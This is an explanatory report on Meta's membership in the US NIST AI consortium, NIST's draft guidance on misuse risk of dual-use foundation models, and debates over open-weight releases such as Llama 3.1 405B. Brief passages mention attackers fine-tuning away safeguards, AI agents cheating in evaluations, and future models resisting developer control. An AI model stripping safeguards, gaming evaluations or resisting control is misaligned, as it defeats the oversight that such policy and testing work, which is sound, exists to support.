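# Meta and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

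## What the consortium was and what membership asked of Meta

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) is a group of companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies that the US government convened in February 2024 to develop ways of testing AI systems. It is run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp and develops the Llama models, was among the first members. NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, and Meta was still on the member list that NIST updated that October.

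A company can belong to the consortium without responding to NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models or signing a testing agreement. Under a testing agreement, a developer gives the government access to its models for evaluation.

### Origins

In January 2023 NIST released its main AI document of that year, the AI Risk Management Framework, as a voluntary aid to organisations managing the risks of their AI systems. Applying it required measuring those risks, and the methods for that were immature. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST a set of AI safety tasks. Within days Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the AI Safety Summit in Britain that the United States would create its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, she also used the speech to announce the consortium, through which the institute would work with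 academia, industry and non-profits.

In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) said the two bodies were meant to evaluate advanced models directly, research new evaluation methods and publish guidance. Neither had power over companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*) that the institute was not a regulatory organisation and focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

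The institute also had little money at the start, which gave it good reason to want engineers and tools from other organizations. VentureBeat reported at the launch that a bipartisan group of senators had requested $10 million to set the institute up, but that the status of the request was unclear. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, told the outlet that the institute was "an unfunded mandate".

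### How an organisation joined

NIST published its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register on 2 November 2023. Applicants first sent a letter of interest stating the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and the products, services or data they would use. NIST selected members from those who sent complete letters, first come, first served. Each successful applicant then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. Organisations legally barred from signing CRADAs could join under a separate agreement, at NIST's discretion.

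The notice mentions no fee, but VentureBeat reported that members had to pay $1,000 a year, a trivial sum for Meta. Two hundred members paying that fee would bring in about $200,000 a year, which is a small amount for the institute.

NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, reported that NIST chose 200 organisations from that pool. When the consortium launched on 8 February 2024, NIST put the membership at more than 200. Selection was not a judgement of an organisation's safety record. The first cohort on NIST's published list included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Pfizer, the tractor maker Deere & Company and the New York Public Library.

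The notice only loosely defined what members had to contribute in return. It listed technical expertise in fields such as AI governance, psychometrics and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures), as well as "models, data and/or products", infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers and conferences. Under that wording, a company could probably satisfy NIST by sending a specialist to a few meetings.

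NIST set the consortium nine tasks, including developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, testing environments, red-teaming methods and tools for authenticating digital content. Another task covered the secure development of generative AI, with particular attention to dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious risks to security or public safety as well as bring benefits.

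The notice did not require members to give NIST an unreleased model, let NIST test a model before release, hold back a release, or follow the guidance that the consortium helped write. When the institute wanted such access, it negotiated separately. In August 2024 NIST announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had little point if the companies' consortium membership, which began in February, had already given the government access to their models. A signed CRADA could require more than the public notice did, and NIST's FAQs refer readers to the CRADA for the terms on intellectual property. Neither NIST nor Meta appears to have published Meta's signed copy.

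### Meta's entry and its stake in open weights

NIST's February 2024 list names the company as "Meta", without a legal suffix, subsidiary or research division. NIST labeled a few others, such as Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, "Provisional Member", but not Meta.

Insurance Journal (2024) quoted Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying the company was "enthusiastic about being part of this consortium" and about working closely with the institute. He argued that industry, government and civil society had to cooperate to create common standards for safe AI. Crouse reported that Clegg made the statement to NIST, so it was probably written for the launch. In it, Clegg did not commit Meta to providing any models, datasets or staff, or to joining a working group.

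Meta had a real interest in common standards because it publishes the weights of many of its models. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. A model has open weights when its developer releases them, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Meta (2024) explained its use of the word "open" that March in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a sister agency of NIST that was studying such models. It meant models whose weights it makes public for research and commercial use, under a licence and an acceptable use policy. Meta does not routinely release the training data, so "open" here covers less than the phrase "open source", which Meta also uses, might suggest.

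Meta told the agency that a determined and well-resourced actor could defeat every technique Meta knew of for regaining control of released weights. It also conceded that a developer cannot patch an open model as it would ordinary software. A dangerous capability found after release is therefore much harder to deal with than one that testers find beforehand. Meta wrote that NIST's work on risk measurement would help it decide "how and whether" to release certain models.

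Meta therefore asked the government to fund the institute adequately, speed up its work, and standardise threat models and evaluations. It argued that requiring particular benchmarks by law was premature until experts agreed on them, and it wanted the US government to resist foreign governments' demands for access to models. The consortium suited this position well because it was voluntary, developed shared measurements and could not compel anyone.

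In the filing, Meta listed five initiatives on model evaluation in which it took part, including the MLCommons working group on AI safety and the AI Alliance, which it had founded with IBM. It did not mention the consortium, which it had joined the month before. By contrast, Murray's *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI* introduced the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford, to NIST as a member of the consortium. Meta's omission matters little, because its list came under the heading of industry initiatives, which a government consortium is not, and the consortium had barely started work.

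### The working groups and their results

During 2024 the consortium divided into five working groups, covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (AI-generated material and how to identify it), evaluations of model capabilities, red-teaming, and model safety and security. By December it had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. They met in person for the first time that month, at the University of Maryland, and presented three pieces of work.

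The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage risk. It applied to NIST's generative AI profile, the risk framework's companion for systems that produce content such as text and images. Members had been studying how companies could share this information in a common form, which would let outsiders compare developers' practices.

The second concerned chemical and biological misuse, and how to tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Members reported lessons on assessing a model's capabilities, threat modelling (working out who might misuse the model and how) and designing evaluations. Meta had similar work under way. In its March filing, the company said it had tested whether Llama 2 could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and had engaged outside specialists for future models, with an emphasis on chemical and biological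 risks.

The third dealt with safeguards against deliberate misuse. NIST's summary refers specifically to models "deployed as a service", meaning models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and cut off abusive users. Meta runs such services, including its assistant in WhatsApp, but the findings would apply only partly to Llama weights that someone else has downloaded and altered.

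All three were interim products. NIST described key findings, paths for further research, and challenges with next steps, but it did not announce a finished standard or credit any company by name.

### How far the record shows Meta taking part

Membership is the weakest evidence of a company's role in the consortium, and it is all that is available for Meta. NIST's list confirms that Meta was a member, but no public document shows that a Meta employee joined one of the five working groups or attended a consortium workshop. Nor does any attribute a result to Meta, whether a dataset, a test or a passage of text.

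Raimondo held a roundtable with members to mark the consortium's launch. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium* names representatives of Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, among others, and does not mention Meta. The list may be incomplete, since the readout states only that attendees "included" those organisations, and one absence from a ceremonial event would mean little anyway.

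Other members' participation is better documented. White, Malaika and colleagues reported that people from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI, had joined all five groups. Meta's activity elsewhere is also easier to trace. AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* lists Joe Spisak, a Meta employee, as co-lead with someone from IBM, and gives the group's meeting schedule. The consortium has no equivalent page that would show whether Meta took part. NIST's account of the December meeting named no companies, so the lack of any mention of Meta is only weak evidence that it did nothing.

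Meta may also have been represented through other organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, announced in February 2024 that it was joining the consortium as a founding member (*FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*). According to the Forum, Meta and Amazon joined it on 20 May 2024, so for the consortium's first three months the Forum represented only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

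After May, lessons Meta learned could have reached NIST through the Frontier Model Forum without Meta's name on them. The Forum says its member firms share lessons on how frontier models might threaten public safety and how to evaluate and reduce the risks, and that it uses those lessons to inform standards bodies, among others. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, two other groups in which Meta was active, were also on NIST's member list. No public record shows a particular Meta contribution reaching NIST through any of the three groups.

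### Reputation or technical exchange

A sceptic would say that Meta improved its reputation cheaply. For a reported $1,000 a year and a signature, it could associate itself with the government's safety effort while it argued against early binding rules on open models. Other members also saw publicity value in joining. Clifford Chance (2024), an international law firm, issued a press release saying that it had joined "leading AI stakeholders", though it develops no frontier models. Clegg's statement was similar publicity, expressing goodwill without giving specifics.

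On a more generous view, Meta and NIST each had something to offer the other. Meta's filing describes more than 350 people taking part in red-teaming Llama 2, a public benchmark for cybersecurity risks called CyberSecEval, and Llama Guard, a classifier that filters harmful requests and responses. NIST was short of money and needed this kind of material. Meta stood to gain tests that governments and rival developers would accept, and some influence over their design before anyone made them compulsory. This exchange is a plausible reason for Meta to join, though it may have wanted the publicity too.

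The value of the bargain also depends on how far the institute drew on its members. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a consortium member, urged the institute to use the consortium's expertise to "develop, red-team, and fine tune" its draft guidance on misuse. Their request suggests that the consortium had not been central to the drafting. Even a diligent member may have had less influence on the institute's publications than the launch announcements implied.

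Attendance records from the working groups would help decide between the two views, as would drafts with named contributors, a NIST evaluation built on a Meta dataset, or a Llama release document that credited a consortium method. The quickest check would be to read Meta's letter of interest. NIST required every applicant to describe its intended role and contributions in this letter, and warned that it would not treat the contents as proprietary.

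## Guidance on misuse risk and what it means for open weights

Joining the consortium did not oblige Meta to follow the institute's guidance, but that guidance is the clearest record of what the US government thought a developer should do before publishing a powerful model. The main document is NIST AI 800-1, which the US AI Safety Institute released in draft on 26 July 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Three days earlier, Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. The institute released a second draft in January 2025. Both drafts are voluntary and deal mainly with a model's original developer.

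NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, well above the size threshold. Whether it meets the rest of the definition depends on how much it could help someone cause harm.

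Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents and faults such as bias. Marginal risk is the part of misuse risk that the model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a would-be poisoner can find a recipe in a library, a model that recites it adds little risk, but a model that could work out why the poisoner's first attempt failed would add more.

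### The seven objectives applied to Llama 3.1 405B

NIST organised the first draft around seven objectives, each with suggested practices. The first objective is to anticipate misuse before building the model. The developer draws up threat profiles, each combining a type of attacker, a harmful task and the capabilities that would help. It also estimates the new model's abilities from similar existing models. For Llama 3.1 405B, one profile might be an amateur who wants help planning a chemical attack. An open-weight developer can do this as well as any other, but its list of possible attackers has to include anyone with enough hardware to run the model.

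Under the second objective, the developer decides how much misuse risk it will accept and plans what to do if a model exceeds that level. This also works for open models. Meta did not publish thresholds of this kind until February 2025, seven months after releasing Llama 3.1.

The third objective, preventing theft of the model, applies poorly to open weights because theft is no longer a concern once Meta has offered the weights for download. NIST allowed for this by asking for protection only where secrecy is needed to manage misuse. Security still matters between the end of training and publication, because a developer that has not finished testing may decide to keep the weights private.

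For open models, the most important objective is the fourth, measuring the risk. NIST wanted developers to assess what an attacker could do with the weights and the freedom to connect the model to other tools. If attackers could put in more effort than the testers had, developers should account for the difference when interpreting the results. NIST recommended using outside experts with no stake in the outcome for red-teaming.

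Meta reported two relevant experiments in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Both measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The cybersecurity study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. They first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with the internet but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found no significant uplift in the number of attack phases either group completed.

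In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. Control teams could use only the internet. The others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta again found no significant uplift, whether it analysed the chemical and biological scenarios together or separately, and concluded that release posed a low risk. The paper does not give the number of teams or their scores.

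These results are evidence in favour of the release, but they have limits. "No significant uplift" means the study did not detect a difference, and 31 people in a group is too few to detect a small one. The order of the hacking stages probably makes the result a little stronger, because people had the model in the second stage, when practice from the first should also have helped them. The planning exercise tested what people could write down, which is easier to study than whether they could make anything work in a laboratory. Meta also did not describe any group that used a version of Llama fine-tuned for the attack, an option that open weights give a capable attacker. Finally, the results apply to a 2024 model, and models have become far more capable since.

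The fifth objective is to widen access to a model only when the developer has the misuse risk under control. NIST treated publishing weights as one way to widen access, along with offering a model through an online interface. A company that hosts its model can start with a small audience and add filters as problems appear. Meta instead had to make one large decision about the 405B weights. It offered its Llama Guard filter to people building on the model, but someone planning an attack could leave the filter out.

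The sixth objective, monitoring and responding to misuse, fits open weights worst. The main methods are to watch online interfaces for abuse and to restrict access when something goes wrong. NIST acknowledged that people running a downloaded model can avoid direct monitoring, and suggested that developers consider other mechanisms, without naming any. It advised developers who cannot reduce access to plan how misuse would affect their future releases. If someone had found a dangerous capability in Llama 3.1 405B that August, Meta could have taken down its own copy and changed the next model, but it could not have deleted the copies people already had.

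Other practices under this objective suit open models well. NIST recommended that developers pay for reports of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. With open weights, researchers can also study the model without an account that the developer might close.

The seventh objective, being open about how the developer manages risk, raises no special difficulty. NIST asked for regular public reports on test results and safeguards, and for advice to companies that build on the model. Meta's paper did part of this by describing its uplift studies, but it omitted the number of teams in the chemical and biological study, so outsiders cannot judge how large an effect that study could have detected.

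### What the second draft changed

In January 2025 the institute issued a longer version, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It kept the seven objectives but loosened several of them. Developers no longer had to set a level of unacceptable risk as a separate practice, but were to match each expected capability with suitable safeguards, taking into account costs, benefits and their own risk tolerance. The objective on theft became one about unauthorised access, with "if necessary" added to its title. The second draft also removed cancelling a risky release from the options developers were told to consider, leaving only modifying or delaying it. In the appendix, it replaced the option of not developing a dangerous model at all with delaying its development.

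In the first draft, NIST asked developers to compare a model's help with that of other available tools when they assessed each threat. In the second, NIST stated at the outset that the whole document applied to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. A company like Meta could now argue that the guidance did not cover a capability already available from a search engine or a rival's open model.

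NIST removed a passage from the main text warning that publishing weights can severely limit monitoring and response, but kept a warning in the appendix that developers have few ways to undo such a release. It also added a suggestion that developers offer a model through an online interface first, learn how people use it, and publish the weights later. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would have meant running the model as a service before releasing the weights, but Meta published them on the day it announced the model.

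In a new section, NIST described roles for eight other groups in the supply chain, including cloud companies, platforms that host models, businesses that adapt them, app stores, outside evaluators and the public. A hosting platform could forbid harmful uses in its terms and look for evidence of them. The appendix advised developers of open models to set up a channel for reports of misuse and to work with hosting platforms against versions of a model altered to cause harm. This division of labour is sensible, since a business that runs a modified Llama can see how its customers use it and Meta cannot, though it does nothing about a malicious user who runs the model privately.

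Some of the loosening matched what industry had asked for. SIIA, the software trade association, had complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike, and wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if it could not offer technical guidance on them. In the second draft, NIST accepted that current science might not let developers fully achieve every objective, and that a developer's size and resources might affect how it applied the practices.

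The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Its comment on the first draft began by welcoming a Federal Trade Commission statement about open-weight models. Meta co-founded the Alliance, so this comment is the closest thing to a statement from Meta, but the Alliance wrote it on behalf of a broad membership.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, wanted the guidance to cover more than misuse. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but asked for further guidance on accidents and on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second draft still covered only deliberate misuse.

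There is no known comment from Meta itself on either draft. This is only weak evidence that it didn't submit one, because NIST accepted comments by email and the official dockets could contain one from Meta. CITP (2024), a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the docket number for the first draft as 240802-0209, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) gives the number for the second as NIST-2025-0001.

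### Does open release need stricter checks?

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. A developer cannot take back published weights. Meta conceded as much in its March 2024 filing.
2. People who download a model can remove its safeguards through further training, and the developer cannot see what they do next.
3. Testing before release will miss some dangers. Attackers may have more time than testers, and can use tools and techniques that did not exist when the tests took place.
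4. A mistake about a hosted model therefore lasts until the developer notices and fixes it, while a mistake about an open model is permanent.
5. People should demand more evidence before a decision they cannot reverse, so a developer should test a model more thoroughly before publishing its weights.

One of NIST's recommendations is consistent with this conclusion, though NIST did not adopt the conclusion as a rule. The first draft advised developers to consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk they will accept, and to make it larger when the risk is severe or uncertain. The second draft kept the advice but described the margin as a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk anticipated in the real world. The margin for an open release has to cover more uncertainty, because the developer must allow for years of modifications by other people.

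Supporters of open models argue that the irreversibility of release hardly matters if a model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which NIST cited in the first draft. They proposed that anyone warning of a threat should first establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. They found that research at the time was too thin to determine the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. NIST noted in the second draft that attacks often require physical equipment and materials, and that controls on those materials may matter more than anything a model can do.

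Another argument for open weights is that they help defenders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), published with Llama 3.1, that open models should be safer because many more people can examine them. He added that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check.

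The reply is fairly convincing for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta compared the model with the internet, the right sort of baseline, and did not find that the model helped attackers. The reply would be much weaker for a model that was found to help them, because it would then matter a great deal that the release can't be undone.

It also has two general weaknesses. The first is that each open model becomes one of the "existing tools" against which developers judge the next, so a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a lot. This became a practical matter in 2026, when NIST was evaluating open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. An American developer can fairly say that holding back an equivalent model would protect nobody, but every other company can make the same argument.

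The second is that defenders benefit more in some fields than in others. A company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can often fix the flaw within days, but vaccines and treatments for a new pathogen take much longer to develop and distribute. The case for openness is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, and a single standard for both would probably be too strict for cybersecurity or too lax for biology.

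### Meta's own thresholds

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, a few weeks after the second draft. The framework covers catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent, identifies scenarios that could lead to them, and tests whether a model would help someone carry one out. It then places the model in one of three categories.

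| Category | What the model would do | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, with no adequate way to reduce the risk | Stop development and restrict access to a small group of experts |
| High | Give significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it | Do not release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift | Consider release, with suitable safeguards |

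Meta's approach has much in common with NIST's. Its scenarios resemble NIST's threat profiles, and the word "uniquely" makes marginal risk part of the test for the highest category, so a model does not qualify if attackers could do the same thing without it. Meta's rules are firmer than NIST's second draft in one respect, because they specify a point at which the company will stop developing a model.

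Meta's catastrophic categories are also narrower. They leave out the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent, both of which NIST included. This is a significant gap, even if Meta addresses the problem through other policies, because open-weight image and language models make such material hard to police for the same reason they make other misuse hard to police. Meta itself also decides which category a model belongs in. That decision depends largely on what Meta counts as "significant" uplift, and the framework sets no number for it.

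### An unfinished document and a new draft on uplift

NIST appears never to have finalised AI 800-1. The Institute for Security and Technology sent its comments on 14 March 2025, after a new administration had revoked the executive order behind the guidance. NIST's list of the institute's work, which runs to November 2026, includes the second draft but no final version. The institute did continue the series with AI 800-2 and AI 800-3. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, on testing language models with standard sets of tasks, and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. AI 800-3 covered the statistics of test results. Neither topic requires the institute to say when a developer should hold back a model's weights.

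NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, returned to a central question of the misuse guidance. It introduced a public draft, NIST SP 2400-801, on practices for evaluating uplift. By then the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (SI).

The second draft of AI 800-1 had already explained why such studies matter. People and models often work on a task together in ways that testers cannot separate into human and machine steps, and NIST wrote that testing the two together is then the only way to get a directly meaningful measure of performance. But developers have largely had to design these studies themselves. Meta chose its own volunteers, tasks and scoring in 2024, which makes its results hard to compare with another company's. Agreed methods would make such comparisons easier and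 give outsiders a firmer basis for questioning a claim that a model adds no significant risk. SP 2400-801 is still a draft, and anyone, including Meta, can comment on it until 22 February 2027.

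## How the renamings changed the institute and the consortium

The institute had its third name and the consortium its second by November 2026, when the institute released its draft on uplift. The two bodies changed names at different times, and only the consortium's new name came with a contract amendment for members to sign.

| Date | The institute | The consortium |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute Consortium |
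| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No change |
| May 2026 | No change | NIST AI Consortium |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | No change |

For almost a year after the institute changed its name, the consortium Meta belonged to kept the old one. Whether the renamings altered Meta's relationship with the government depends on whether the institute's mandate changed, whether the members' work changed, and whether Meta behaved differently.

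### The institute's tasks before and after June 2025

In August 2024 NIST said the institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI systems. It said the institute's tests and guidelines would help speed up safe innovation in the United States and abroad.

Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute had no power to limit anyone.

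The institute's tasks changed less than Lutnick's words suggest. CAISI would still write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers the same areas.

The department also gave CAISI work that NIST's 2024 description had not mentioned. CAISI would assess the capabilities of "adversary" AI systems, track their adoption, and look for foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later). For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. On this point the institute moved towards the position Meta had taken in its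 March 2024 filing.

The word "safety" does not appear in the six tasks, but the instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" may matter more. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model helps a novice find a software flaw, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would resist its developer's control. A cautious official could take the phrase as a reason not to study loss of control. The wording does not forbid such work, though, and the institute's research blog has since covered cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which safety researchers also study.

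Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Shortly before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described a draft press release in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities. The planned name still contained "safety", so the administration seems to have removed the word late.

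Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. A critic in Tech Policy Press saw the new international role as an attempt at "capture" rather than collaboration, but conceded that the earlier institute had also been a place for the United States to assert its dominance.

Carson is right about the testing for severe misuse, which continued almost intact. Carvao's argument is stronger on the purpose of the work and on subjects outside national security. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, Brookings reported. After that, a developer could expect less help from NIST with a model's wider social effects, but much the same help as before with bioweapons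 risks.

Axios pointed out that funding would be a better test of the government's priorities than the name or the task list. The signs in mid-2025 were mixed. The institute had narrowly avoided major cuts earlier that year, and the administration was proposing to shrink NIST's budget but, according to MacKenzie, maintain funding for AI research.

### The change to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in their official communications. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order uses the term much more broadly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), SI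 incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That would include a spam filter as well as a Llama model, and the institute had not switched to studying only superhuman machines.

The institute had its third name by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that the Commerce Department announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other edits replace mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

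Wiley also noted that the order left existing contracts unchanged unless an agency later modified them. The order therefore did not change Meta's CRADA. The consortium kept "AI" in its name, although NIST now invites applicants to help it build a measurement science for super intelligence.

A change in who runs the institute could matter more than this change of vocabulary. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. NIST has long protected its reputation for staying out of politics, and a developer might reasonably see a test differently if the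 people in charge of it reported to the president's staff.

### New terms for consortium members

The consortium's language began to change more than a year before its name did. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised CRADA that removed terms about safety and fairness and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". The following month, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive against such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

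This was a substantive change, at least on paper. Researchers can check whether a model makes more errors about one group of people than another, though they may argue over which errors count. "Ideological bias" is harder to test for, because evaluators with different politics may disagree about which answers are neutral. It is not publicly known whether Meta signed that version, or whether any member changed its research because of it.

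NIST's current call for applications is consistent with Wired's account of the deletions. It asks for expertise in security vulnerabilities, governance, explainability, psychometrics and several other fields, but not in safety or fairness. It also omits red-teaming, which NIST requested in 2023. The phrase "ideological bias" does not appear on the page. The phrase may still be in the CRADA itself, but NIST provides the template only to qualifying applicants.

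### The 2026 reorganisation

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium, called for new members and said the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to a recommendation in the administration's 2025 AI plan. FedScoop called the announcement the first news of the consortium in some time and wrote that NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The second claim is slightly too harsh, since NIST published an account of the December 2024 meeting, but it is fair for the year and a half that followed.

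NIST replaced the earlier working groups with six task groups:

- One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. NIST then passes them to the private-sector bodies that develop standards.
- Another builds tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in an existing NIST evaluation programme called ARIA.
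- A group on evaluation and measurement methods looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models.
- The documentation group produces templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
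- The chemical and biological security group shares ways of measuring AI capabilities relevant to those fields.

Synthetic content and red-teaming no longer have their own groups. But the official vocabulary does not fully reflect the research. The BENGAL group is still studying misinformation, a word the administration had told NIST to remove from its risk framework.

Two of the groups overlap with Meta's existing work. Meta told the government in 2024 that it releases model weights together with model cards, which are short documents describing a model, and the documentation group could standardise these cards. The chemical and biological group covers the same subject as one of the studies Meta ran on Llama 3. NIST did not assign any of the six groups to test members' unreleased models. Its announcement does not mention CAISI, although the consortium began as the institute's channel to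 industry.

NIST described the chemical and biological group as a restart, which implies that the earlier group had stopped. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August. So membership may have involved little or no work for Meta or anyone else for much of the time before then. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether the work resumed, because NIST promised the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members.

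Existing members had to sign an amendment to their CRADAs but did not have to reapply. NIST requires each organisation to name in its CRADA everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally or temporarily. Meta's signed agreement should therefore name any staff it has in the consortium.

The amended CRADA also restricts members' publicity. Members may use a set paragraph saying that they are working with NIST on measurements to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI" and that NIST endorses no products. They may also repost NIST's announcements, but they need NIST's clearance for op-eds. A statement like the one Nick Clegg gave for Meta at the launch would probably break these rules. Meta's silence about the consortium since the summer of 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of inactivity, and membership is now worth less to Meta as publicity.

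### Meta's place on the current list

The member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 includes "META". It has about 190 entries, a few of them apparent duplicates, while NIST earlier put membership at more than 280 organisations. Pfizer, Stability AI and Clifford Chance are among those no longer listed. NIST has not explained the difference. It sent the amendment only to original members whose CRADAs were still active, and some organisations may have declined it or let their agreements lapse.

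The listing is good evidence that NIST counted Meta as a member in October, but weaker evidence that Meta had accepted the new terms. NIST does not say that it removed every organisation that had not signed, and it may have kept members on the list while they were still reviewing the document.

If Meta had been missing from the list, that would not have proved that it had left, because an error in its amendment could have delayed its signature. NIST's FAQs describe amendments that had to be corrected because they gave the wrong company name or lead researcher. The list also does not show which task groups a member has joined.

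### Meta's statements and conduct

In its March 2024 filing, when the institute was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Meta described the institute's work on classifying risks, building benchmarks and arranging outside checks as "so important". Meta also wanted the United States to lead cooperation among the AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up.

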